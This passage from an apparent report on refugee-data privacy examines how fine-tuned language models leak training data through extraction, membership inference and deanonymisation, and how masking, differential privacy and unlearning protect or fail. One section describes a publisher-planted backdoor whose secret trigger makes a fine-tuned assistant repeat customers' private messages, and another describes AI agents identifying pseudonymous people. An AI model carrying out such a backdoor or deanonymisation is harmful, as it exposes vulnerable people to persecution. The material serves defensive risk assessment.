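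The attack worked better when the attacker knew more. Given the whole conversation with the personal details redacted, it found the city for 22.6% of people, compared with 8.0% before fine-tuning. Anyone who obtained both an agency's redacted notes and its fine-tuned model would have a somewhat better chance of matching names to places, even if the agency thought it safe to give the notes to researchers and the model to a partner.

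Larger models leaked more. When an attacker had a short summary of a person's symptoms, fine-tuning a model with three billion weights did not improve the attacker's success rate at guessing the person's email address within five tries. Fine-tuning raised that rate by 4.8 points for a model with seven billion weights and by 13.8 points for one with 14 billion. Agencies with the best models may therefore face the greatest risk.

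These success rates are modest. A persecutor who ran 1,000 names through the model and took 50 guesses for each would have about 160 correct email addresses mixed into a list of 50,000. He could message every address and see who answered. Checking 50 cities for each person would be much harder, and if he already had good informants in those cities, he would hardly need the model.

### Adapters

Many organisations fine-tune only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original model's weights unchanged. The adapter is a separate file, often a small fraction of the model's size, so it is easy to copy, send to a partner or leave on a laptop. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures how much a common type of adapter, known as LoRA, can hold.

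Tan and colleagues adopted a method from Morris and colleagues, who trained models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns, so any improvement in predicting it must come from storing it. Morris and colleagues found that models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Tan and colleagues got 2 to 3.4 bits per weight for adapters, and estimated that a typical adapter for a model of seven billion weights could hold about ten megabytes of random data. That is enough for more than three million seven-digit phone numbers at 23 bits each, if the adapter stored nothing else, including whose numbers they were.

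The measured capacity depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used random labels instead of random text, found about 0.8 bits per weight. Even at that rate, an adapter of this size could hold about four megabytes, so its small file size doesn't protect a few thousand clients. But capacity doesn't show how much an ordinary training run stores or how much an attacker can extract, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

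Tan and colleagues also found that the kind of training matters. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries out its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. The researchers planted random eight-digit numbers in a small model's training data and made three passes over the data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had stored on average 4.5 of a number's 26.4 bits if the number appeared once, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times and 23.8 if it appeared 16 times. At 18.9 bits, the model would write the correct number roughly once in 180 attempts, and at 23.8 bits roughly once in six.

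Reinforcement learning stored none of these numbers, because the model never produced one by chance and so was never rewarded for it. An agency that wanted a more polite assistant, or one better at choosing a language, could therefore train it by reward and probably store much less about its clients. But in an arithmetic test, where the model already gave most of the right answers by itself, reinforcement learning did store some information about particular examples.

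### Base models altered by their publisher

An agency that fine-tunes an open-weight model has to trust the model's publisher. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest publisher can prepare a model so that other people's fine-tuning data can later be extracted from it.

Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user messages from its training data. A customer downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private conversations and deploys it as an assistant. The model still responds to the secret instruction after fine-tuning, so when the publisher sends that instruction, the assistant repeats the customer's private messages. The publisher only has to be able to send messages to the assistant and doesn't need access to the customer's computers.

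Zhang and colleagues tried this on four models with between 3 and 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In the most successful realistic test, they recovered 76.3% of the user messages word for word. If the publisher also knew the first words of the messages, the figure rose to 94.9%. On one model with seven billion weights, they recovered 39.6% of the messages from the altered version and 9.1% from a normal one.

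The attack recovers the user's side of the conversation, which in an aid agency's assistant is what refugees wrote about themselves. It relies on a setting in some popular fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict the user's messages as well as the replies. This setting was the default in the version Zhang and colleagues examined, so an agency's engineer could have used it without choosing to.

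Customers would have trouble noticing, because the altered models did as well as normal ones on standard tests. Asking a model in various ways to repeat its training data exposed the alteration when the secret instruction was an ordinary English request, but not when it was a string of nonsense. Training for more passes over the private data did not remove the behavior and could strengthen it.

Zhang and colleagues altered these models themselves, so their results don't show that any real publisher has done the same. But a state that wanted to track its exiles could use the method by releasing a free model that works well in their language and waiting for aid groups to adopt it. The attack fails if the publisher cannot reach the finished assistant, so an internal tool for caseworkers on a closed network is much safer in this respect than a public chatbot.

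### Asking questions and holding the weights

An outsider who can only send messages to an assistant sees only its replies. The agency can limit how many questions he asks, block replies that contain phone numbers and keep a log that shows someone asking about hundreds of names. These measures help, but Noor and colleagues extracted up to 88.1% of the numbers that appeared ten times by reading replies alone. Their attacker had to know the words that came before the number, which would be hard in free text. In a standard form, those words may be the same for every client apart from the name.

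Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each token, which helps an attacker rank guesses. Furukawa and Oprea's main attack used these probabilities, and they repeated it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that customers can fine-tune but cannot download. Although Google's service reported only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, the attack found the right email address within 50 guesses for 13.2% of names, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning. Keeping the weights on a company's servers reduced the attacker's options but did not prevent the attack.

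Someone who holds the weights has no such limits. He can run the model on his own computer for as long as he likes, test every possible number, and leave nobody else a record of what he asked. Carlini and colleagues estimated that ranking all ten thousand trillion combinations of a 16-digit credit card number would take a single graphics card 4,100 years. At that speed, ranking ten million phone numbers would take about two minutes. Today's far larger models need much longer for each guess, but a government can divide the work among many cards.

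He can also extract text that a chat service keeps out of reach. A public assistant writes only its own side of a conversation, but someone with the weights can make the model write the user's side too, and so produce messages like those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues used this to check what their models had learned, and noted that an outsider could not do it. A captor would therefore have less need of a secret instruction. If the agency built its assistant on a public model, he can also download the original and compare the two to see what the fine-tuning changed.

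An attacker with a stolen copy of the model may also be able to extract more from it as methods improve. Furukawa and Oprea attacked the same fine-tuned model with the standard methods and with their own. Given only a name, the best standard method found the right city for 8.6% of people, and theirs found it for 15.7%. An agency can switch off a public assistant as soon as someone publishes a better attack, but it cannot do anything about weights that a hostile party has already copied.

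### Invented details and missing people

A model that has not memorized a phone number will usually write one anyway. Similarly, a model asked to continue a sentence such as "please send an email to" nearly always supplies something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, 5,000 prompts containing only an empty email header. The replies included 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails, which were part of GPT-J's training data. The researchers could identify the real addresses because they had the emails.

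A persecutor without the original file cannot check the model's output against it. If the model writes that a man's brother was in the police, the man may suffer for it even though the model did not memorize this from its training data. A captured model can therefore endanger people who never dealt with the agency.

Extraction would miss many people in the training file. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing about secrets that appeared once in their repeated-secrets test, Carlini and colleagues failed to extract seven of the ten Enron numbers, and dates of birth were nearly impossible to recover from the medical conversations. But tests that count only exact matches may miss some harm. For example, a model that cannot reproduce a note may still rank "policeman" as the most likely answer to a question about one woman's husband.

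For anyone who captures an agency's office, files such as the conversation log and the retrieval store are far more useful than the model, because reading them requires no guessing. Someone who has either one would have little reason to try to extract data from the model's weights, except to look for people whose notes the agency had already deleted.

The weights matter most when an agency shares them more widely than the files they were trained on. An agency might keep its case notes at headquarters but install the fine-tuned model in 20 field offices, or publish the model so that smaller charities can use it. It might also refuse a ministry's request for the notes and then, as a gesture of goodwill, give the ministry the assistant trained on them.

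## Testing whether a person was in the training data

An official who receives such an assistant may not need to extract any text from it. Membership inference tests whether a record or person was in the training data. If the agency fine-tuned the model only on the files of people who had applied for evacuation, anyone whose file was in the training data is an applicant. A model fine-tuned on witness statements or informants' reports carries the same risk.

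The idea is older than language models. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. If everyone in the mixture has the same illness, detecting a person's DNA there reveals their diagnosis.

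Learning that a person was in the training data endangers them only if the people in that data share something that puts them at risk. If a model were fine-tuned on the files of everyone who ever collected a food ration, confirming that someone's file was included would reveal little about them. The official also has to know what the people in the files have in common, but the agency may well have published that when it announced the assistant.

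### How the test works

To measure how well the model predicts a record, such as a case note, the tester feeds in the record and reads off the probability the model gives each token. Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the training data, so a note the model predicts well may have been among them. But some notes, such as "The family needs food and blankets," are easy for any model to predict, whether or not it was trained on them.

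He therefore runs the same note through a comparison model that never had it in training, and takes the difference:

score = log *p*(note, agency's model) − log *p*(note, comparison model)

If the agency's model gives the whole note a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the comparison model gives it 10⁻⁴⁶, the note is a million times as likely under the agency's model. The score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, which is 6. The last step is to choose a threshold and treat every note that scores above it as part of the training data.

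*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a more careful test. The tester trains many comparison models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to how well each group predicts the record. The tester then checks which curve better fits the target model's result. Training the comparison models takes a lot of computation and requires data similar to the agency's.

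Testing is much easier when an agency has fine-tuned a public model, because the tester can compare it with the original. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that runs each text once through each of the two models and requires no training. It uses only the places where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token is wrong. Where the guess is right, the original model usually gave that token a high probability too, so fine-tuning had little to change. Where it is wrong, fine-tuning still raises the probability of the correct token, but it does so much more consistently for texts in the training file. The test adds up the rises and the falls in probability at these places separately, then divides one total by the other.

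### Why the average is misleading

A test can be right more often than chance and still be useless for identifying anyone. Carlini and colleagues tried the simplest method, which uses no comparison model, on a system that classifies images. It was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training images, only 48% were. Of the 1% it rated least likely, none were in the training data. A persecutor could have used it to rule some people out, but not to choose whom to arrest.

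They also compare two imaginary tests with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. In a register of 5,000 people, the first test would expose five with certainty, and the second would be practically worthless.

Carlini and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate, the share of people outside the data whom the test wrongly flags, at a low level such as 0.1%. They report the true positive rate, the share of people in the data whom it correctly flags. By this measure, the simple test found none of the training images, and their method found about ten times as many as earlier methods.

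### Large training sets and small ones

These tests have limited success on models trained on huge collections of text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models to measure how well the best method could do. When models had gone through their training data once, as is usual, the method scored a text from that data above a text from outside it less than 70% of the time. The test worked better after more passes. For one model, the figure rose from 57% after the first pass to 80% after the tenth.

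The results also show why an agency should not rely on extraction tests alone. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest, 713 were in the training data, compared with half of all candidates. Yet extracting even the easiest of these would have taken an estimated 230,000 attempts.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (October 2026) repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2, an open model with one billion weights, and replaced some of the original text with new documents. They had matched the documents in pairs and chosen at random which one of each pair to insert. The original model served as a near-perfect comparison, better than any real attacker would have. Even so, with a false positive rate of 1%, the standard score identified only 3.8% of documents that had appeared once. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one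 appearance to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers rest on about 100 pairs each. Further training as an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

Small fine-tuning files expose people much more. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, on 10,000 short passages of news. Their test identified 99.0% of the passages at a false positive rate of 1%, and 98.1% at 0.1%. When they trained only an adapter, the share identified at the 1% false positive rate fell to 17.6%. With GPT-2, a much smaller model, that share fell from 82.6% to 1.5%. The choice between full fine-tuning and an adapter therefore affects people's safety, even if an engineer makes it to save computing time.

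Tests on medical records, which are more like an aid agency's files, have so far found less leakage. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) found "limited but measurable" leakage from a model that answers questions about patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. Both predate the test that Ilić and colleagues published in January 2026, so a stronger method might find more leakage.

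### A district of 10,000 people

Suppose a persecutor has a model fine-tuned on a register of 200 people, all from a district of 10,000. He tests everyone in the district with a method that has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 60 of the 200 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 9,800. Of the 158 people flagged, 38% were in the register.

In general, if *p* is the share of candidates who were in the data, the share of flagged people who belong there is

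precision = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, pointed out that researchers usually set *p* at one half, although real attackers often have far fewer members among their candidates. As with a fingerprint search in a large database, the strangers are so numerous that a small error rate produces a long list of them. The table applies published rates to the same district, as if the persecutor had the exact text of each person's record.

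| Test | True and false positive rates | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% and 1% | 60 | 98 | 38% |
| Ilić and colleagues, full fine-tuning | 99.0% and 1% | 198 | 98 | 67% |
| The same with a stricter threshold | 98.1% and 0.1% | 196 | 10 | 95% |
| Ilić and colleagues, adapter only | 17.6% and 1% | 35 | 98 | 26% |
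| Banaei and colleagues, one appearance in a large training set | 3.8% and 1% | 8 | 98 | 7% |

False positives become a bigger problem when searching a whole country. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 1,000 members among a million candidates. A test that finds 80% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly.

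Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, conclude from such arithmetic that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They reviewed tests on systems that classify data and count a test as reliable only if at least 95% of the records it flags were in the training data. Below that level, they argue, a person can plausibly deny having been in the data. This standard is sensible for a court, but such deniability protects people much less from someone who does not have to prove anything, like the soldiers who took the Afghan goat herder away for interrogation.

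A persecutor could also use his list of 158 people as a first step, perhaps by sending men to all 158 homes. Someone picked at random in the district has a 2% chance of being in the register, compared with 38% for someone on the list. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) re-ran the method of Carlini and colleagues on better-trained models. They accept that weak results may still supply "targets for further investigation". When 1% of candidates were members, precision often fell to between 60% and 70%. When they repeated the training and the test with the strictest thresholds, the method flagged largely different records, so who ends up on the list depends partly on chance.

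The persecutor probably would not know how many of the 158 were mistakes. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that someone testing another party's model cannot reliably estimate the false positive rate, because he does not know what the training data was or how its owner chose it. The test's seller could truthfully advertise that it had wrongly flagged only one person in 100 in the laboratory, and the persecutor might take that to mean that 99% of the people on his list are guilty.

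The mistakes would also be unevenly spread across the district. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training a model on many scientific papers made similar papers that they had left out easier for it to predict, and this gain was larger than the extra gain from being in the training data. When they compared 13 of the left-out papers with posts from a question-and-answer website, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. In the same way, training a model on the files of some residents of a persecuted village could make the other residents look as if their files had been included, especially if the persecutor compares them with people from the capital.

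The 98 people wrongly flagged would also be the hardest to protect. If the agency learns that a hostile party has its model, it can warn the people in its register but has no reason to think of anyone else. Britain limited its secret relocation scheme to Afghans in the leaked spreadsheet, and a similar scheme would exclude everyone the persecutor had wrongly listed.

### What the persecutor needs to have

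The test has a serious practical limitation because the persecutor needs a text to test, and most experiments assume that he has the record word for word. If he has the agency's case notes, he hardly needs the model, and if he has only a list of names, he has nothing to feed into it. This limitation mostly holds for notes that caseworkers wrote and never sent outside the agency.

This protection is weaker for texts that exist elsewhere. An applicant for evacuation may have a letter on his phone about his work for a foreign army, with nothing to show whether he sent it. If the agency trained a model on such letters, the test could show whether he did. A persecutor who knows the agency's standard form could also fill it in with each person's name, date of birth and village from the civil register. None of the experiments above tested records rebuilt this way, and any wrong detail would weaken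 the signal.

User-level tests check whether any of a person's writing was in the training data, and they do not require the texts the model trained on. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues collect a few other texts by the same person, score each one against the original public model and average the scores. A persecutor might use messages from a relative's phone or social media posts as these texts.

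The results depended heavily on the kind of writing. On the Enron emails, the test ranked a sender in the training data above one outside it 88% of the time. The figure was 66% for news websites, which were counted as users, and 56% for Reddit commenters, where guessing would give 50%. The Enron file had only 136 senders, each with a large share of the text, and emails contain names and signatures. An agency's file of conversations with a few hundred refugees would be more like the Enron file than like Reddit.

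Even on the Enron emails, the test found only 4.4% of the senders at a false positive rate of 1%, which is a handful of people because there were so few senders. In the district of 10,000, the same rates would flag about 9 people correctly and 98 wrongly. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test found 27.9% of the senders, which in the district would mean 56 people flagged correctly and 490 wrongly. A researcher would reject that threshold, but someone who cares more about missing an enemy than about arresting the wrong person might prefer it.

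User-level tests would work less well on case notes, because caseworkers write the notes rather than the people they describe. The tests might instead reveal which caseworkers' notes the agency had used, and so who had worked for it. That could be dangerous in places such as Yemen, where the authorities have detained aid workers accused of spying.

A persecutor who has none of the text of a person's record may still know some facts about them. Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Fragments to Facts*, fine-tuned models on medical notes and gave the attacker a few scattered terms from a patient's note, such as "hypertension". The attacker then measured the probability the model gave to another condition and compared it with the probability from a model that had not trained on the patient. At a false positive rate of 2%, the attack identified 9.5% of the conditions that were in the notes.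 The attack assumes that the person's note was in the training data and tests what else the note contained. Someone who already knows that a woman registered with the agency, and knows her village and the number of her children, could try the same method to test whether her record contains the term "policeman".

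## Limiting what a model can remember, and removing it later

A test for the word "policeman" fails if the word was never in the agency's training notes. An agency can remove identifying details from its notes before training, train in a way that limits how much any one person's data affects the weights, or try to remove a person from the finished model. The hard case for all three methods is an enemy who has a copy of the weights and can alter the model as well as query it.

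### Taking out names and numbers

Detection software searches text for names, phone numbers and other personal details, so that the agency can delete each one or replace it with a label such as "NAME". If the agency does this before training, an enemy who takes the weights can get the removed details from the model only by chance. The details that training stores best are the name and number at the top of every note about a family. These are usually in fixed fields, so the agency can leave them out when it exports the notes, without using a detector.

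The detector will miss some details in the free text. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) gives 95% as the practical benchmark for the share of direct identifiers a tool should find in clinical notes, and lists recent systems that found between 86% and 99.6%. Suppose a tool that finds 95% reads 12 notes that each mention a woman's name once. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 12 is 0.95¹², or 54%. But a tool that overlooks an unusual name in one note will probably overlook it in the others too. Most people are then safer than this figure suggests, but a few will have their names left in the training file 12 times.

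Off-the-shelf tools for finding sensitive details can do much worse than 95%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four of them against documents labelled by hand. Microsoft's open tool Presidio caught 97% of the documents that contained a US social security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. The study recorded 11 kinds of sensitive detail, seven of which none of the tools could detect.

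De-identification tools can miss the very details a persecutor wants. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose detector on hospital notes. The detector found none of the professions and 12.6% of the healthcare organisations. The study's own tool, built for such notes, found every patient's name and 72.7% of the professions. A general tool might therefore leave "policeman" in a case note, where it may be the most dangerous word.

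Names are harder to detect than numbers because they vary so much between cultures. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports that, across 32 test collections, the company's detector scored an average of 0.78 out of 1 for email addresses and 0.40 for people's names. Detection is harder still in languages with little labelled training text, according to *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which reports much better results in 13 such settings from combining fixed search patterns with a language model. An agency that writes its notes in Dari or Rohingya would need to test a detector on a few hundred of them before trusting it.

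### What the remaining details give away

If a detector worked perfectly on the message from the woman who asked for insulin, it would remove her phone number. The message would still show that she is a policeman's wife, has a diabetic son, and is staying with her sister beside the grain market. A local official could use those details to find her without a computer.

Language models make this kind of search possible for people who don't know the place. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed the identifying details, then an AI agent with web search tried to identify the person. The agent named 226 users (67%) correctly and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so working through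 5,000 case notes would cost at most $20,000.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how well masking names prevents identification. They generated 822 interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person, and removed the direct identifiers. AI models with web search then tried to name the person, and the five best set-ups succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. Next, they took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person correctly and masked the remaining names with Presidio. Average success on these interviews fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Masking changed 0.42% of the characters, because the identifying details were usually in ordinary wording, such as a job mentioned together with a project and a period of time.

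Both experiments used people with a public life online. Most refugees don't have one, so a web search would probably identify far fewer of them. But a persecutor may have his own lists, and Lermen and colleagues also built a method to match two collections of text. A model extracts identifying facts about each person, an embedding search produces a shortlist, and a second model picks the most likely match and rates its confidence. The method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn page, with 99% of its matches correct, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. Joining two lists used to require a shared field such as a phone number, but this method needs only overlapping descriptions. It might therefore match masked case notes to a police personnel file, although neither study tried anything like that.

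Wen and Li found stronger measures than masking, but all had drawbacks. Replacing the telling details with plausible false ones cut average success to 34.2%, though some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details could also lead a persecutor to a stranger who happens to fit them. Instructing the model not to identify anyone worked best, cutting average success to 21.6%, but a persecutor who runs his own model can leave the instruction out. Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models.

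Someone who has only the weights must extract a passage before working out whom it describes, and passages that appeared once in training rarely come out. Masking the training data, even imperfectly, is therefore worth doing for a model that might be stolen. Masking gives much less protection if the masked file itself is stolen, so an agency should guard that file as carefully as the original.

### Training with a limit on each record

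Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation. When the computation is training, the result is a set of weights. Let *D* be a training file, *D*′ the same file with one record changed or removed, and *M* a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of files and every set *S* of possible models,

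Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

In words, no outcome becomes much more likely because one record was in the file. The increase is limited to a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000.

The standard way to achieve this changes each training step, as Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DP-SelFT*. The software takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction and distance that the record would push the weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C* to length *C*. With *C* = 1, a routine note about blankets with a gradient of length 0.8 is unchanged, while a note containing a judge's phone number, with a gradient of length 20, is shortened to 1. The software then adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion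 to *C*, divides by the batch size and adjusts the weights. The noise is large enough to hide whether any single record was included, but the model still learns general patterns because many records push the weights the same way.

Every step that uses the data uses up some of the privacy budget, ε. By the simplest rule the amounts add up, so 100 steps at 0.05 each would use 5. With modern accounting methods, one can prove a smaller total for the same training.

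### What the limit means in a district of 10,000

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *S* be all the models for which a persecutor's test would report that a certain woman's record was in the training file. If it was, the probability of landing in *S* is the test's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

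TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

which is the form in *That which we call private* (2019). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that the definition is equivalent to a set of limits of this kind on false alarms and missed detections.

In the district of 10,000 people with 200 in the register, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the people not in the register flags 98 of them. If the agency trained its model with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, that test can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the people in the register, or about five. The best published test on an ordinary fine-tuned model would have identified 198. The table shows how quickly the protection weakens as ε rises.

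| ε | Most register members a test can catch | Outsiders wrongly flagged | Highest share of flagged people who are in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 200 | 98 | 5% |
| 2 | 15 | 98 | 13% |
| 3 | 40 | 98 | 29% |
| 4 | 109 | 98 | 53% |
| 5 | All 200 | 98 | 67% |

Picking people at random would give 2%, so a persecutor learns very little at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the formula gives more than 100% for this threshold, so it no longer provides any guarantee. These figures are upper limits for the best possible test, and known attacks usually do much worse. Researchers therefore often accept an ε of 8 or 10, in effect assuming that attacks will stay weak.

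With a small ε, the protection holds even when the enemy has the weights. Later computation can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The guarantee still applies if he fine-tunes the model, compresses it or attacks it with a method not yet invented. No other method of fine-tuning on personal files offers this guarantee.

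Differential privacy limits how much a woman's risk can rise because the agency included her record, but it does not stop the model from learning things about groups. If most policemen's families in the district are in the register, the model may learn that, and a persecutor could use it against a family that never registered.

### Protecting a person instead of a record

The differential privacy guarantee covers whatever the software counts as one record. If that is one note, a woman with 12 notes gets less protection than a woman with one. By the simplest rule, ε = 1 for each note becomes ε = 12 for a person with 12 notes, and e¹² is about 163,000, a bound too loose to give her meaningful protection. Better accounting lowers her ε, but she is still less protected than the woman with one note. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua,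 Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Enron emails, where the median sender had two messages in the training file and the busiest had 5,049.

Chua and colleagues tested two remedies. An agency can cap the number of notes it uses per person and set the noise to match that cap, or it can average the gradients from all of one person's notes in a batch and shorten that average, so that the person counts as one record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, recommends protecting whole users or larger groups whenever possible, but acknowledges that very large groups make the method much harder to use.

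Neither remedy covers what other people's files say about the woman. Her sister's and mother-in-law's files may also mention the policeman. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with the example of an email wishing someone a good recovery from surgery, which reveals something about the recipient although only the sender wrote it. The paper's method assigns each record to everyone it concerns, then selects a set of records in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times. The largest such set is too hard to compute in general, but in the paper's tests a simple procedure that picks records one at a time did about as well as more elaborate versions.

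Emails list their senders and recipients, but a case note may say only "her brother", so the agency would have to identify such people across thousands of notes. That would create a map of which families are connected, and a persecutor would find the map more useful than the model. Ganesh and colleagues say a holder should keep such a map confidential.

### What the protection costs

Training a model this way makes it less capable. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with one billion weights, from the start with ε of at most 2. It answered 11.2% of the questions on a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Google model of about the same size. Google judged it roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, but detected no memorization when it checked about a million samples of the training text. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024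 tokens separately, even when a sequence is repeated, so a person whose details appeared in many documents has less protection than the figure of 2 suggests.

Fine-tuning a finished model privately reduces performance less, depending on the task. Sha and colleagues trained existing models on only 1,024 records to sort text into categories, for example by whether a review was positive. Their best average accuracy on RoBERTa, a 2019 model, rose only from 74.5% at ε = 1 to 76.7% at ε = 10. On a weaker model, the average rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. But they describe the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial. These guarantees cover single records, and protecting whole people reduces performance more. When Chua and colleagues protected whole senders in the Enron emails, their small model predicted words less well. It was in effect choosing between 29 words at each step at ε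 = 8 and 35 at ε = 1, up from about 20.

An agency might accept such losses in software that grades complaints by urgency, but they are harder to accept in software that answers questions. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then had it write articles on those subjects. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8, and 32.9% without any fine-tuning on those articles.

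In a second experiment, they planted invented facts in a small model's training data. With ε of 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. This would keep a model from learning a refugee's address, as intended, but also a new clinic's address, unless the clinic appeared far more often than that. Models trained with differential privacy also spread their guesses over more words, so they make more false statements.

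All of this is harder with small files. Noise added to protect privacy may have little effect on a batch of half a million records, the size VaultGemma used, but it can obscure the useful patterns in a file of 200 evacuation applicants.

### Unlearning

If a model has already stored someone's details, the agency can try unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One common method runs training backwards on the notes to be forgotten, adjusting the weights to make their text less probable, while training normally on other notes so that the model doesn't forget everything else. Ideally, the result would match a model retrained without the forgotten notes, and good tests use such a model as the standard.

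Some methods called unlearning leave the model's weights unchanged and filter the questions or the answers. They may work for a public assistant, but someone who takes the weights gets the original model without the filter.

Asking a model directly about a person is the weakest test of whether that person's data has been removed. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 19 removal methods to personal details from the Enron emails. They tested each method by asking directly, then by putting examples in the prompt, and finally by fine-tuning the model further to see whether the details returned. Most methods had changed mainly the model's last layers and left traces in the earlier ones, from which further training could recover the details. When Chen and colleagues tried two improvements of their own, further training still recovered about 30% of the details with one and 32% with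 the other.

Information that a model has been trained to forget can be recovered with a simple trick. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on invented details of 400 people and then made it forget some of them. When they asked one of the altered models for a postcode, it produced nonsense. Training backwards had pushed the correct letters and digits to the bottom of the model's ranking, so they recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes by always choosing the least likely letter or digit. This method requires access to the model's weights.

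### When forgotken details come back by themselves

Routine compression, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer digits, can undo unlearning even if nobody attacks the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Averaged over the unlearning methods that tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models still had 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits each, they had 83%.

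The cause is that unlearning changes each weight very little. Rounding maps a weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w* / Δ)

If unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.43 and the weights are then rounded to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.4 and the change is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) shows that rounding often erases changes smaller than half the rounding step.

Later work has made the problem of rounding restoring forgotten knowledge look more manageable. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose results mostly survive rounding the model's weights to 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues had tested news articles and the Harry Potter books. When Hu and colleagues repeated the test with personal details, rounding brought back very little. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025)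 reports that rounding and clever prompts did not restore forgotten knowledge in one model, but further training did.

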